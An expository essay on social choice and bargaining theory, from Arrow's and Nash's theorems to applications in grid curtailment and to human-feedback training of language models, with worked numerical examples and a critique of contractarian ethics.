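In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a group's ranking could come from nothing but each member's own ranking. He wanted a rule that works for every possible set of individual rankings and always gives a complete, consistent group ranking. He also required:

- **Unanimity:** if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
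- **No dictator:** no one person's preferences always decide.

Arrow proved that no rule can do all this when there are three or more options. Majority voting, for example, fails to give a consistent ranking. If three people rank the options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

Utilities contain more information than rankings, so one might hope they would solve the problem. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, a tutorial for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, explain what utilities add. They start from the *welfarism theorem*, which has three conditions: the Pareto principle, independence of irrelevant alternatives (now applied to utilities), and continuity, which stops tiny errors in the numbers from causing large jumps in the ranking. If a rule meets these conditions for every possible set of utilities over at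 least three outcomes, there is a single continuous function W such that

X is at least as good as Y exactly when W(utilities in X) ≥ W(utilities in Y)

Only people's utilities can affect how the outcomes rank. If Ann has a utility of 9 in X because she stole from Bob, X ranks where it would have without the theft, unless the theft changes somebody's utility. Anyone who thinks theft is bad in itself therefore has to reject one of the conditions.

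The theorem doesn't identify W. If nobody can compare Ann's utilities with Bob's, the only possible W is a dictatorship. In a two-person example, Ann prefers X to Y by 3, and Bob prefers Y to X by 2. Without a common scale, we can multiply either person's numbers by any positive amount, so the verdict must stay the same if Ann's gain becomes 0.003 and Bob's becomes 2,000. A formula that ranks X above Y here must rank Ann's preferred option higher in every conflict. It can't treat every conflict as a tie without violating the Pareto principle. Measuring how strongly each person feels therefore doesn't escape Arrow's problem unless we can also compare those strengths between people.

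### What each formula needs to know

The formulas need different kinds of comparison, as we can see by changing the numbers:

| Change | Sum picks | Product picks | Minimum picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | Y | Z |
| Multiply Bob's utilities by 10 | Z | Y | X |
| Add 6 to Bob's utilities | X | X | X |
| Take the square root of everybody's utilities | Y | Y | Z |

If a change carries no real information, it shouldn't affect the choice. Hall and colleagues use this principle to work out which formulas are admissible. (They write in terms of costs, so their minimum utility appears as a maximum cost.)

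**If gains are comparable but levels are not**, we can say that Ann gains more than Bob loses, but not which of them is better off. Adding a constant to one person's utilities must then leave the ranking of outcomes unchanged, and weighted sums are the only rules that also meet the welfarism theorem's conditions.

**We can compare people's levels of utility but not their gains.** We can say who is worse off, but not by how much. Applying the same order-preserving transformation, such as the square root, to everyone's utility must therefore leave the ranking of outcomes unchanged. If the formula also treats people alike, it must rank outcomes by the utility of whoever holds a fixed position, such as the worst-off, the median or the best-off.

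**Nothing is comparable.** The only way to avoid a dictatorship is to relax a condition. Hall and colleagues let the ranking depend on one fixed benchmark outcome as well, which leads to the product of everybody's gains over the benchmark. Adding 6 to Bob's utilities then adds 6 to his benchmark too, so his gains don't change. (John Nash derived the same product from conditions on bargaining.)

**Both gains and levels are comparable.** The formula is then the average utility plus a term that depends on how far each person is from the average. One example is

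W = (1 − γ) × average + γ × minimum

where γ is between 0 and 1.

Comparing people's utilities narrows the choice, but settling it also requires a value judgement. Knowing only who is worse off is as consistent with maximising the utility of the *best-off* person as with maximising that of the worst-off. To get the minimum, Hall and colleagues add an equity requirement: if a worse-off person gains at a better-off person's expense, the result is never worse, provided their order stays the same and nobody else is affected. This requirement is a moral principle that doesn't follow from any information about utilities.

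Knowing more about how Ann and Bob compare can leave us with more to decide. Even if we could fully compare both their gains and their levels, we would still have to choose γ, which sets how much inequality matters. W ranks X first when γ is below 1/5, Y first when it is between 1/5 and 1/3, and Z first when it is above 1/3.

### Whose solar power should the grid refuse?

Hall and colleagues apply this to *curtailment*, in which a grid operator refuses some of the solar power that households could supply because the lines can't carry it all. Suppose one household can supply 10 kilowatts and another 4. The second is at the far end of the line, where each kilowatt uses up twice as much capacity, so the first household's supply plus twice the second's can't exceed 12. Three common rules give different results:

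| Rule | First household supplies | Second household supplies | Power refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total curtailment | 10 | 1 | 0 and 3 |
| Equal curtailment | 8 | 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Largest product of supplies | 6 | 3 | 4 and 1 |

The rules correspond to the sum, the minimum and the product. Kilowatts are easy to compare, but their value to each household may not be. If the households have the same equipment and tariff, the operator can reasonably add their losses. If a refused kilowatt costs them different amounts and the operator can't find out those amounts, the product is safer, because multiplying one household's losses by any positive constant doesn't change how the product ranks the options. The benchmark here is the outcome in which the operator refuses all the households' power.

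According to *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), full comparability between households is hard to justify without detailed measurement of what energy does for each customer. This gives the product an advantage, but the operator still has to justify the benchmark. If the first household had a right to supply 2 kilowatts whatever happened, the benchmark would be 2 and 0, and maximizing the product of gains would give the households 7 and 2.5 kilowatts.

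### Can the options supply the scale?

In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) measure inefficiency without relying on an outside benchmark or an outside comparison between people. They consider only *efficient* outcomes, in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. They rescale each person's utilities so that the worst efficient outcome for that person is 0 and the best is 1, then take the average across people. An outcome's inefficiency is how far its average falls below the highest one available. They prove that six conditions determine this measure, apart from the choice of unit.

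In the opening example, Ann's rescaled utilities are 1, 0.4 and 0, and Bob's are 0, 0.67 and 1. Y has the highest average, 0.53, while X and Z have 0.5. Multiplying Bob's original numbers by 10 doesn't change the rescaled utilities or their averages.

But if we remove Z, Ann's utilities become 1 for X and 0 for Y, Bob's become 0 and 1, and the two outcomes tie. Removing an option that nobody was going to choose has changed the ranking of the other two. Gonczarowski and Segev allow this by requiring independence only when each person's best and worst efficient outcomes stay the same. The method also does compare people, because its conditions give equal importance to each person's whole range, even if Ann's runs from death to health and Bob's from one dessert to another.

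*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) instead argues that some utilities are comparable, and restricts Arrow's framework to sets of utilities that meet a definition of comparability. This gives the sum a better foundation, but only for people whose utilities fit the definition.

### Who is on the list?

Suppose a third person, Cat, gets nothing from X or Y and 5 from Z. X had the highest sum when we counted only Ann and Bob, but with Cat included the totals for X, Y and Z are 10, 9 and 13, so Z is now highest. The result changes even though the formula and Ann's and Bob's utilities stay the same. A requirement to treat everybody alike doesn't settle whether to count Cat, because it applies only to the people already being counted.

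In the curtailment example, the operator counts households with solar panels, but not neighbours who may have to buy more expensive power instead. It also counts each household equally, so somebody who lives alone has as much weight as a family of five. Hall and colleagues note that weights can correct for the number of people each party represents, but the designer has to choose to use them.

AI developers make a similar choice when they collect feedback. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) separates the welfare objective a trained model should serve from the decision about whose feedback to collect. A model trained on a perfectly egalitarian objective can still serve a group badly if the developer collected little feedback from its members.

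### The voting rule inside human feedback

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this amounts to a voting rule when people disagree. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the standard method ranks responses by their *Borda score*, the chance that a random person prefers a response to a random alternative.

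Suppose three of five people prefer response P to response Q. Then we add R, a slightly worse rewording of Q. The three rank the responses PQR and the other two rank them QRP. P beats a random alternative 60% of the time. Q beats P 40% of the time and R every time, an average of 70%, so Q now ranks first. Adding R reverses the order of P and Q, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

Developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair. This changes the voting rule, though it looks like data cleaning. The method then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, and P comes first again because it beats both Q and R.

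### Counting the model as a party

Some researchers choose a welfare formula openly. In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to maximise √(U × L), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. U gives a weight of 0.5 to answer quality, 0.2 to a suitable length and 0.3 to avoiding long reasoning. L gives 0.4 to answer quality, 0.2 to length and 0.4 to correctly setting out and solving a game between the user and the model.

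They justify the formula with three conditions. It should treat both sides alike, rise when either side gains, and be zero if either side has zero welfare. They consider the family

(½U^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

which gives the average at ρ = 1, approaches √(U × L) as ρ nears 0, and approaches the minimum as ρ falls without limit. The condition about zero welfare excludes every positive ρ, including the average. But negative values of ρ meet the three conditions as well as the product does, at least when both sides have positive welfare. In the opening example, the product chooses Y, while ρ = −2 chooses Z. The conditions therefore reject the sum without selecting the product.

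The product worked better in training. Zhu and colleagues compared it with a reward that weighted U and L equally, and the product led to higher values of √(U × L) on all four test sets. That is expected when training on the same measure, but in their results the product also led to a higher *sum* on all four, for example 1.03 against 0.92 in mathematics. This is good evidence that the product is a more useful training signal, but not that it is the right way to rank outcomes.

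Counting the model's score also lowered the user's. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded the product instead of user welfare alone, U fell from 0.74 to 0.66 on ambiguously worded questions and from 0.75 to 0.62 on safety questions. Before accepting that trade, one would want to know why the model's score should count as much as the user's.

### When the formulas agree

The choice of formula sometimes makes little difference. Cobben and colleagues tested language models in high-stakes dilemmas and considered the sum, the minimum and the product of the players' gains over their lowest payoffs. All three formulas gave the same best outcomes in 90% of the scenarios, including every scenario that wasn't a game of Chicken. In Chicken, the sum often gives a tie between mutual cooperation and an outcome in which one side gives way, while under the minimum and the product, mutual cooperation alone is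 best.

This makes their results more robust, but it depends on the games they chose. All six types are symmetric, because Cobben and colleagues wanted to study strategic problems separately from differences in power. The formulas' results differ most when one party can gain much more than another, as in the opening example. Mohamed and colleagues compared learning agents and found different winners by total reward and by Nash welfare. The scores in the high-stakes dilemmas also count only the two players, whichever formula is used.

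### Discovering rules for a prescribed goal

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, conclude that cooperative norms "can be discovered rather than prescribed". Six language-model agents in two teams gathered materials for building projects, and every ten turns the simulation eliminated whichever agent had contributed least. The agents could also attack or steal from one another. A second program repeatedly rewrote their written rules and kept the versions that scored best on

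0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

The evolved rules scored 0.556, compared with 0.249 for rules telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 0.332 for rules that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote. The best rules the search found told agents to deposit materials immediately, and messages and other social actions fell from 62% of all actions to 1%. But the researchers had prescribed the goal, including a penalty for conflict. A search that rewarded productivity alone would better test whether peace emerges by itself. Peace might emerge, since agents with rules that encouraged sabotage completed only 26% of their projects.

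Kumar and colleagues call the productivity term utilitarian and the survival term Rawlsian, after John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. But survival here is the fraction of agents still alive, which is an average, not a minimum. It was also one third under all three sets of rules above, so it can't explain why the evolved rules won. The evolved, helpful and sabotaging rules ranked in the same order under all 27 combinations of weights the researchers tried, but every combination penalised conflict.

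### Harsanyi's theorem as a design rule

Other AI researchers cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses it to justify considering only weighted sums of people's utilities. The paper leaves the weights open and takes the scale of each person's utilities from a model of how people choose. If Ann's utilities for two responses differ by d, her chance of choosing the better one is 1/(1 + e^(−d)) under this model. Choosing it 73% of the time implies a d of 1, and 95% implies a d of about 3. With equal weights, people who answer consistently therefore count for more than people whose answers vary, though their answers may vary only because they find the question hard.

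Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise the sum while limiting the harm to any individual. In the opening example, requiring that everyone get at least 2 changes the choice from X to Y, and requiring at least 4 changes it to Z. Such limits are sensible, but the designer's choice of limit can matter more than the sum.

Fixed weights fail when people disagree about facts, as in Ann and Bob's bet on the rain. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that a machine serving several people must give more weight over time to whoever predicts its observations better, if it is to satisfy the Pareto principle by each person's own expectations. With Ann's forecast of 90% and Bob's of 10%, equal weights would become nine to one in Ann's favour after it rained. Both would accept this in advance, since each expects to win, but Bob then loses influence over the machine's values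 because he was wrong about the weather.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to making people's combined preferences the target at all. It argues that some options may be incomparable even for one person, and that comparisons between people need a moral justification that utility theory can't provide. It also points out that the answers developers collect may not measure welfare. If most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, adding up their answers measures enjoyment but leaves out the writers' claims, so a veto for copyright holders might be fairer.

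Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards for its role, negotiated by the people affected. This avoids having to place every possible outcome on a single scale, and people may well find it easier to agree on rules for a medical assistant than on the relative value of all their aims. But somebody still has to decide who takes part and what makes an agreement fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a fair starting position for bargaining, or principles nobody could reasonably reject, and both are ethical standards.

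### Why state the axioms?

Hall and colleagues defend axioms because they make the designer's requirements explicit, even if every formula depends on values and a designer could choose axioms that lead to the answer they already wanted. Their procedure ends with publishing the formula and the comparison behind it. An operator might state that the formula gives all losses equal weight because the households have identical equipment and pay the same tariff. A household with a different tariff can then show that the reason is false, and someone who cares about the worst-off can object to the sum even if the reason is true.

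That is a good defence, because designers who don't state their values still build them into their systems. Few language model users know whether the developer kept every vote or only the majority's. But Zhu and colleagues published every weight in their formula, so anyone can see that 40% of the model's "welfare" consists of reasoning the way its designers wanted.

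## Can bargaining between self-interested parties produce fair terms without assuming fairness?

If Ann and Bob can bargain over the terms themselves, they don't need a designer to choose a formula. Neither has to care about the other, because each can refuse any deal that is worse than no deal. If they would settle on fair terms this way, fairness would come from their self-interest and the situation, and nobody would have to specify it.

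### Nash's four axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out to calculate what two rational people should each expect from a bargain. He describes every possible deal by two numbers, Ann's utility and Bob's, and lets them agree on lotteries between deals. The *disagreement point* is what each party receives if bargaining fails. Nash assumes four things about the deal they reach:

- **Efficiency:** no other available deal is better for both.
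- **Symmetry:** if swapping the two people's utilities leaves the set of possible deals unchanged, both get the same utility.
- **Independence of scale:** changing the zero or unit of one person's utilities doesn't change the deal.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if some deals become unavailable, but not the one they would have chosen, they still choose it. (Arrow's condition of the same name is about rankings.)

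Only one rule satisfies all four. It picks the deal with the highest product of gains:

(Ann's utility − her utility without a deal) × (Bob's utility − his utility without a deal)

The proof is short:

1. Measure utilities from the disagreement point, in units that make the deal with the highest product worth 1 to each person. By independence of scale, this doesn't affect their choice.
2. No available deal now has a sum above 2. If one did, a lottery that usually gave (1, 1) and occasionally gave that deal would have a product above 1.
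3. Imagine that every deal with a sum of at most 2 were available. By symmetry and efficiency, they would choose (1, 1).
4. Remove the imaginary deals. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, they still choose (1, 1).

The rule therefore doesn't require comparing people's utilities. In the running game, with mutual defection as the disagreement point, it selects mutual cooperation even if we multiply Column's payoffs by ten. In Nash's own example, Bill swaps a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5, but the units are arbitrary, so this doesn't mean Bill gained more.

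### Splitting 100

Suppose Ann and Bob can share 100 if they agree how to split it, and each values money in proportion to its amount. If neither has anything to fall back on, the product x(100 − x) is highest when Ann's share x is 50. If Ann is sure of 40 without a deal, the product is (x − 40)(100 − x), which is highest at 70. Ann keeps the equivalent of her 40, and they split the other 60 equally. In general, if Ann can fall back on a and Bob on b, Ann gets

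50 + (a − b)/2

Attitudes to risk also affect the terms. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, imagines the European Union negotiating with a candidate country that wants a high tariff on European goods. If the candidate becomes more cautious, with utility rising as the square root of the tariff, the agreed tariff falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The same change in Bob's utilities would leave him with 33 of the 100. Poorer people often have more reason to avoid risk, so Nash's rule may well favour the rich.

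However, comparing utilities doesn't necessarily help the poorer side. Nalebuff (2019) recalls a negotiation over $5 million in which the richer side asked for $4 million. It claimed to need more money to gain as much utility, because money mattered much less to it.

### Taking turns to make offers

Nash justified his symmetry axiom, which can look like a fairness requirement, by assuming equal bargaining skill. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein showed how equality can arise without any such axiom. In his model, as explained in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), Ann proposes a division of a total of 1. Bob accepts, or refuses and makes a counter-offer one round later, and they keep alternating offers with no fixed end until one is accepted. Each round of delay multiplies the value of any share by the discount factor δ.

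Let s be the share that a proposer gets. If Bob refuses, he becomes the proposer a round later, which is worth δs to him now. Ann therefore offers him exactly δs and keeps the rest, so

s = 1 − δs, which gives s = 1/(1 + δ)

Ann gets 67% when δ is 0.5, about 53% when it is 0.9 and just over 50% when it is 0.99. As both bargainers become more patient, the advantage of going first shrinks and the shares approach equality.

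No other division is a subgame perfect equilibrium. Let M and m be the highest and lowest shares a proposer could get in any such equilibrium. Bob accepts anything above δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. He refuses anything below δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. The gap M − m is therefore at most δ times itself, so it must be zero. Bob can threaten to refuse anything under 80%, but Ann knows that he wouldn't carry out the threat.

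The equal split depends on equal patience. When the players can reply almost instantly, each one's share is proportional to the *other's* discount rate, so if Ann discounts the future at 5% a year and Bob at 10%, Ann gets two thirds. Someone who needs the money for this month's rent is therefore in a weak position, however rational they are.

The result also depends on how delay reduces each party's payoff. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 100, and each round of delay lowers Ann's payoff by 1 and Bob's by 2, with no discounting. Ann then gets all 100 if she proposes first and 99 if Bob does. If three players take turns proposing and must all agree, every division can be an equilibrium once δ is at least 1/2.

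Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connect this model to Nash's product. They also study a version in which people settle because talks might break down. In both versions, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to agree becomes very small.

In these models, the split also depends on how Ann is assured of her 40. If she receives it when talks break down by accident, or has an equivalent income while they continue, the split is 70 to 30. But if she gets the 40 only by walking out, the split stays at 50 each, because Bob knows she won't leave 50 for 40. If she could get 60 elsewhere, Bob would have to give her 60, but not the 80 that Nash's formula would give with 60 as the disagreement point. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested this prediction against the conventional one, and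 it did well.

### An equal share of one's best hope

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a different solution from different axioms. It gives both people the same fraction of the largest utility gain each could get without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. When both value money in proportion to its amount, this again gives 50 each, or 70 to 30 if Ann has 40 assured. When Bob's utility is the square root of his money, he gets 38 instead of the 33 he gets under Nash's solution.

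The two solutions differ over how the split should change when the options do. Suppose a new rule stops Ann from taking more than 50 of the 100, and both again value money in proportion to the amount. Nash's solution stays at 50 each, since that deal is still available. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives Ann only about 33, because the most she could get has fallen to 50 while Bob's maximum is still 100.

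Nash's solution can also give an odd result when a new deal is added. Suppose Ann and Bob can choose deals worth (100, 0), (0, 100) or (75, 75) to them, or lotteries between these deals. Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's both give each person 75. If a deal worth (100, 70) becomes available, Nash's solution switches to it and Bob loses 5, even though the new deal only added to what they could achieve. Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with a requirement that rules out such losses, and their solution gives each person about 77 through a lottery. No solution that satisfies Nash's other three axioms can meet both that requirement and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

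One way to choose between them is to ask which solution real bargaining would produce. Hervé Moulin designed a game that leads selfish players to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The players bid probabilities for the right to make the first proposal, and a referee then runs a lottery using the winning bid. In *Social Contract II*, Binmore (1988) asks who organised this game and why anyone would obey its rules. This is a fair criticism if the game is meant to model ordinary bargaining, where people can more easily take turns making offers.

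### Gauthier: morality by agreement

*Contractarians* hold that moral rules get their authority from an agreement that self-interested people would make. David Gauthier developed the most influential modern version in *Morals by agreement* (1986). Margaret Moore quotes his aim of generating morality "from the non-moral premises of rational choice".

Gauthier's bargainers measure each person's concession as the share of their best possible gain that they give up, and choose the deal that makes the largest concession as small as possible. With two people, this is essentially Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. In the example where Bob gets 38, each concedes 38% of their best possible gain.

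They also need a reason to keep the agreement when they could gain by cheating. Gauthier's answer is the *constrained maximiser*, who keeps agreements with people disposed to do the same, even when breaking one would gain more. A *straightforward maximiser* cheats whenever there is something to gain. In the running game, two constrained maximisers get 2 each, while a straightforward maximiser gets 1 if others can recognise it, much as FairBot detects a defector from its code. A self-interested person therefore has a reason to become a constrained maximiser.

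The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* reports that many commentators doubt this. Jean Hampton argued against Thomas Hobbes that whatever makes rational people break agreements before a social contract will make them break the contract too. Michael Moehler objects that Gauthier's answer builds morality into his account of practical reasoning. The difficulty is that a person, unlike a running program, can reconsider. Gauthier shows why a selfish person benefits from being *known* to keep promises, but not why that person should keep a promise after the other side has done its part.

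In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating the problem as one of bargaining. He instead described rational people as cooperators who don't pass up mutual benefits, though their only motive is still self-interest. This avoids the difficulty of deriving fair terms from bargaining, but it comes close to making cooperation rational by definition.

### Where may bargaining start?

Suppose Ann and Bob can each grow 20 sacks of grain alone, or 100 in total if they work together. If Ann steals Bob's harvest whenever they don't cooperate, she has 40 sacks without a deal and he has none, so the bargain gives her 70 and him 30. If she can't steal, each has 20 without a deal, and the bargain gives them 50 each.

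Threats can have the same effect. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory to bargainers who can commit themselves to threats. Suppose only Ann can threaten to burn Bob's harvest, and she would lose 5 sacks by doing it. Without a deal, she would then have 15 sacks and Bob would have none, so she gets 57.5 in the bargain, although carrying out the threat would hurt them both.

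Gauthier rules out both starting points with a condition he calls the *proviso*, adapted from John Locke. Under this condition, nobody may bring to the bargain an advantage they gained by making someone else worse off, so Ann and Bob must start from 20 each.

The proviso looks like a moral rule, but Gauthier wanted to derive morality from non-moral premises. He defends it by arguing that people won't keep terms they accepted under coercion. Bob has no reason to go on giving Ann 70 once she can no longer rob him. The argument is good when Ann's power is temporary. But if she can rob him again tomorrow, Bob does better to accept 30 than to return to 0, and self-interest alone gives Ann no reason to accept the proviso. Lehning points out in *Right Constraints?* that bargaining carries any unfairness in the starting position into the outcome. It carries fairness over in the same way, so Gauthier's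 fair terms depend heavily on the proviso.

### Binmore: bargaining from where we are

Binmore tries to do without such a condition. He argues that a theory of the social contract should explain rights and duties, so it can't assume them. His disagreement point is the current state of affairs, and no outside party enforces the agreement.

He gives the example of a firm whose owners and workers are stuck with inefficient practices. Suppose the owners now get 20 and the workers 10, and together they could share 100 by changing these practices. Nash's solution gives the owners 55 and the workers 45. Since neither side trusts the other, they give up their old privileges gradually. If the first changes raised the owners' income to 40 and left the workers' at 10, the owners could stop and renegotiate for 65. Both incomes therefore have to rise by equal amounts at each stage, so that neither side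 gains by reopening the talks.

Binmore admits that gradual exchange has a weakness. If two people trade in small steps and each step costs the giver a cent, a perfectly rational player won't take the last step, and by backward induction neither will take the first. Binmore answers that real people don't bother about a cent, so his account of cooperation without trust depends on people being slightly less than perfectly rational.

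Binmore treats Nash's solution only as a prediction of what rational people would agree to, not as a standard of fairness. In his view, ethical judgements require comparisons between people's utilities, which Nash's axioms exclude, so the solution has "no merit as an ethical concept". To reach something like Rawls's egalitarian conclusions, he puts the bargainers in Rawls's *original position*, where they don't know who they will be.

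But Ann knows that she is Ann. Asking her to bargain as if she might be Bob is asking her to be impartial, and self-interest doesn't obviously give her a reason to agree. A defender could reply that if her society already settles disputes this way, going along may be her best response to what everyone else does. This could explain how a fair convention survives among selfish people, but not why they should prefer it to the many unfair conventions that repeated play can also sustain.

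### Does the bargain just repeat existing power?

If Ann can secure 2 more without a deal, she gets 1 more from the deal. Rawls objected that bargaining without moral limits gives "to each according to his threat advantage". József Sákovics helped develop a model that makes this explicit by having the agreement depend on how open conflict would end.

Binmore accepts much of this and opens his paper with Machiavelli's advice to study power as it is. An agreement that ignored power would probably not last, because the stronger side would refuse it. That is a good reason to consider power when predicting which agreements will survive, but it doesn't make their terms fair.

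Gauthier's proviso excludes advantages gained by force, but not those that come from talent. If Ann can grow 40 sacks by her own skill and Bob can't grow any, she still gets 70. People will disagree about whether she deserves it, and the bargaining theory can't settle who is right.

Another answer is to assume the parties are in symmetrical positions. John Thrasher objected in 2014 that contractarians aren't entitled to assume symmetry, because rationality doesn't imply it. Johanna Thoma defended such assumptions a year later. Rubinstein's model supports Thrasher's point, since two perfectly rational people get different shares if one is more patient.

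Even kindness can weaken a bargainer. Suppose Bob's objective is his own share of the 100 plus a fifth of Ann's. The product of their gains is then highest when Ann gets 62.5 and Bob gets 37.5. Susan Dimock raises this worry about women in particular, since most cultures train them to put others first. Gauthier's bargainers don't care about each other, which protects them from this exploitation. But Donald Hubin replies that real people do care about others, and may not keep a bargain designed for people who don't.

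### Those with nothing to offer

Suppose Ann and Bob can produce 100 units together, and a third person, Cat, can't add anything. Whatever Cat receives has to come from Ann or Bob, so they have no selfish reason to include her. This *excluded-party objection* applies to some severely disabled people and to animals, and critics also raise it about the global poor. Eva Kittay adds that the resulting contract will tend to underestimate the needs of those who care for dependent people.

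People who *could* contribute may be left out too. Charles Mills and Carole Pateman describe white supremacy and male dominance as contracts among the dominant group to exploit everyone else. Contractarians answer that excluding people who can return benefits is irrational because it wastes gains from cooperation. But a dominant group may get more from exploitation than from sharing those gains, just as firms can gain from a cartel at their customers' expense.

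Lawrence Becker argues that self-interested people would include most disabled people in their cooperation. If equipment that costs 10 would let a disabled person produce 30, there is a gain of 20 to share. If the equipment costs 40, there is no gain. For people whose equipment would cost more than they could produce, Becker proposes insurance that guarantees decent care to anyone who needs it. A person with a 1% chance of needing care that costs 100 has good reason to pay a premium of about 1, but someone who already needs it would have to pay 100. Equal premiums are in everyone's interest only if people agree to them before knowing their own condition, which reintroduces Rawls's original position.

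Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that dependent people contribute by trusting those who care for them. When trust is widespread, agreements take less effort to enforce, so everyone benefits. This argument widens the range of people who have something to offer, but it still excludes anyone who can't choose to trust. It also depends on the assumption that people who get used to cooperating lose the urge to cheat.

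Andrew Cohen suggests that a person who can bargain might insist on protection for an animal that can't. Bob could refuse to deal with Jane unless she accepts duties to his dog, Rosko. Rosko is then safe for as long as Bob cares about him and has something that Jane wants, but a stray dog gets no protection. Bob's objective rises with Rosko's welfare, so it meets the test for a prosocial term, and Rosko's protection comes from a value that Bob already had.
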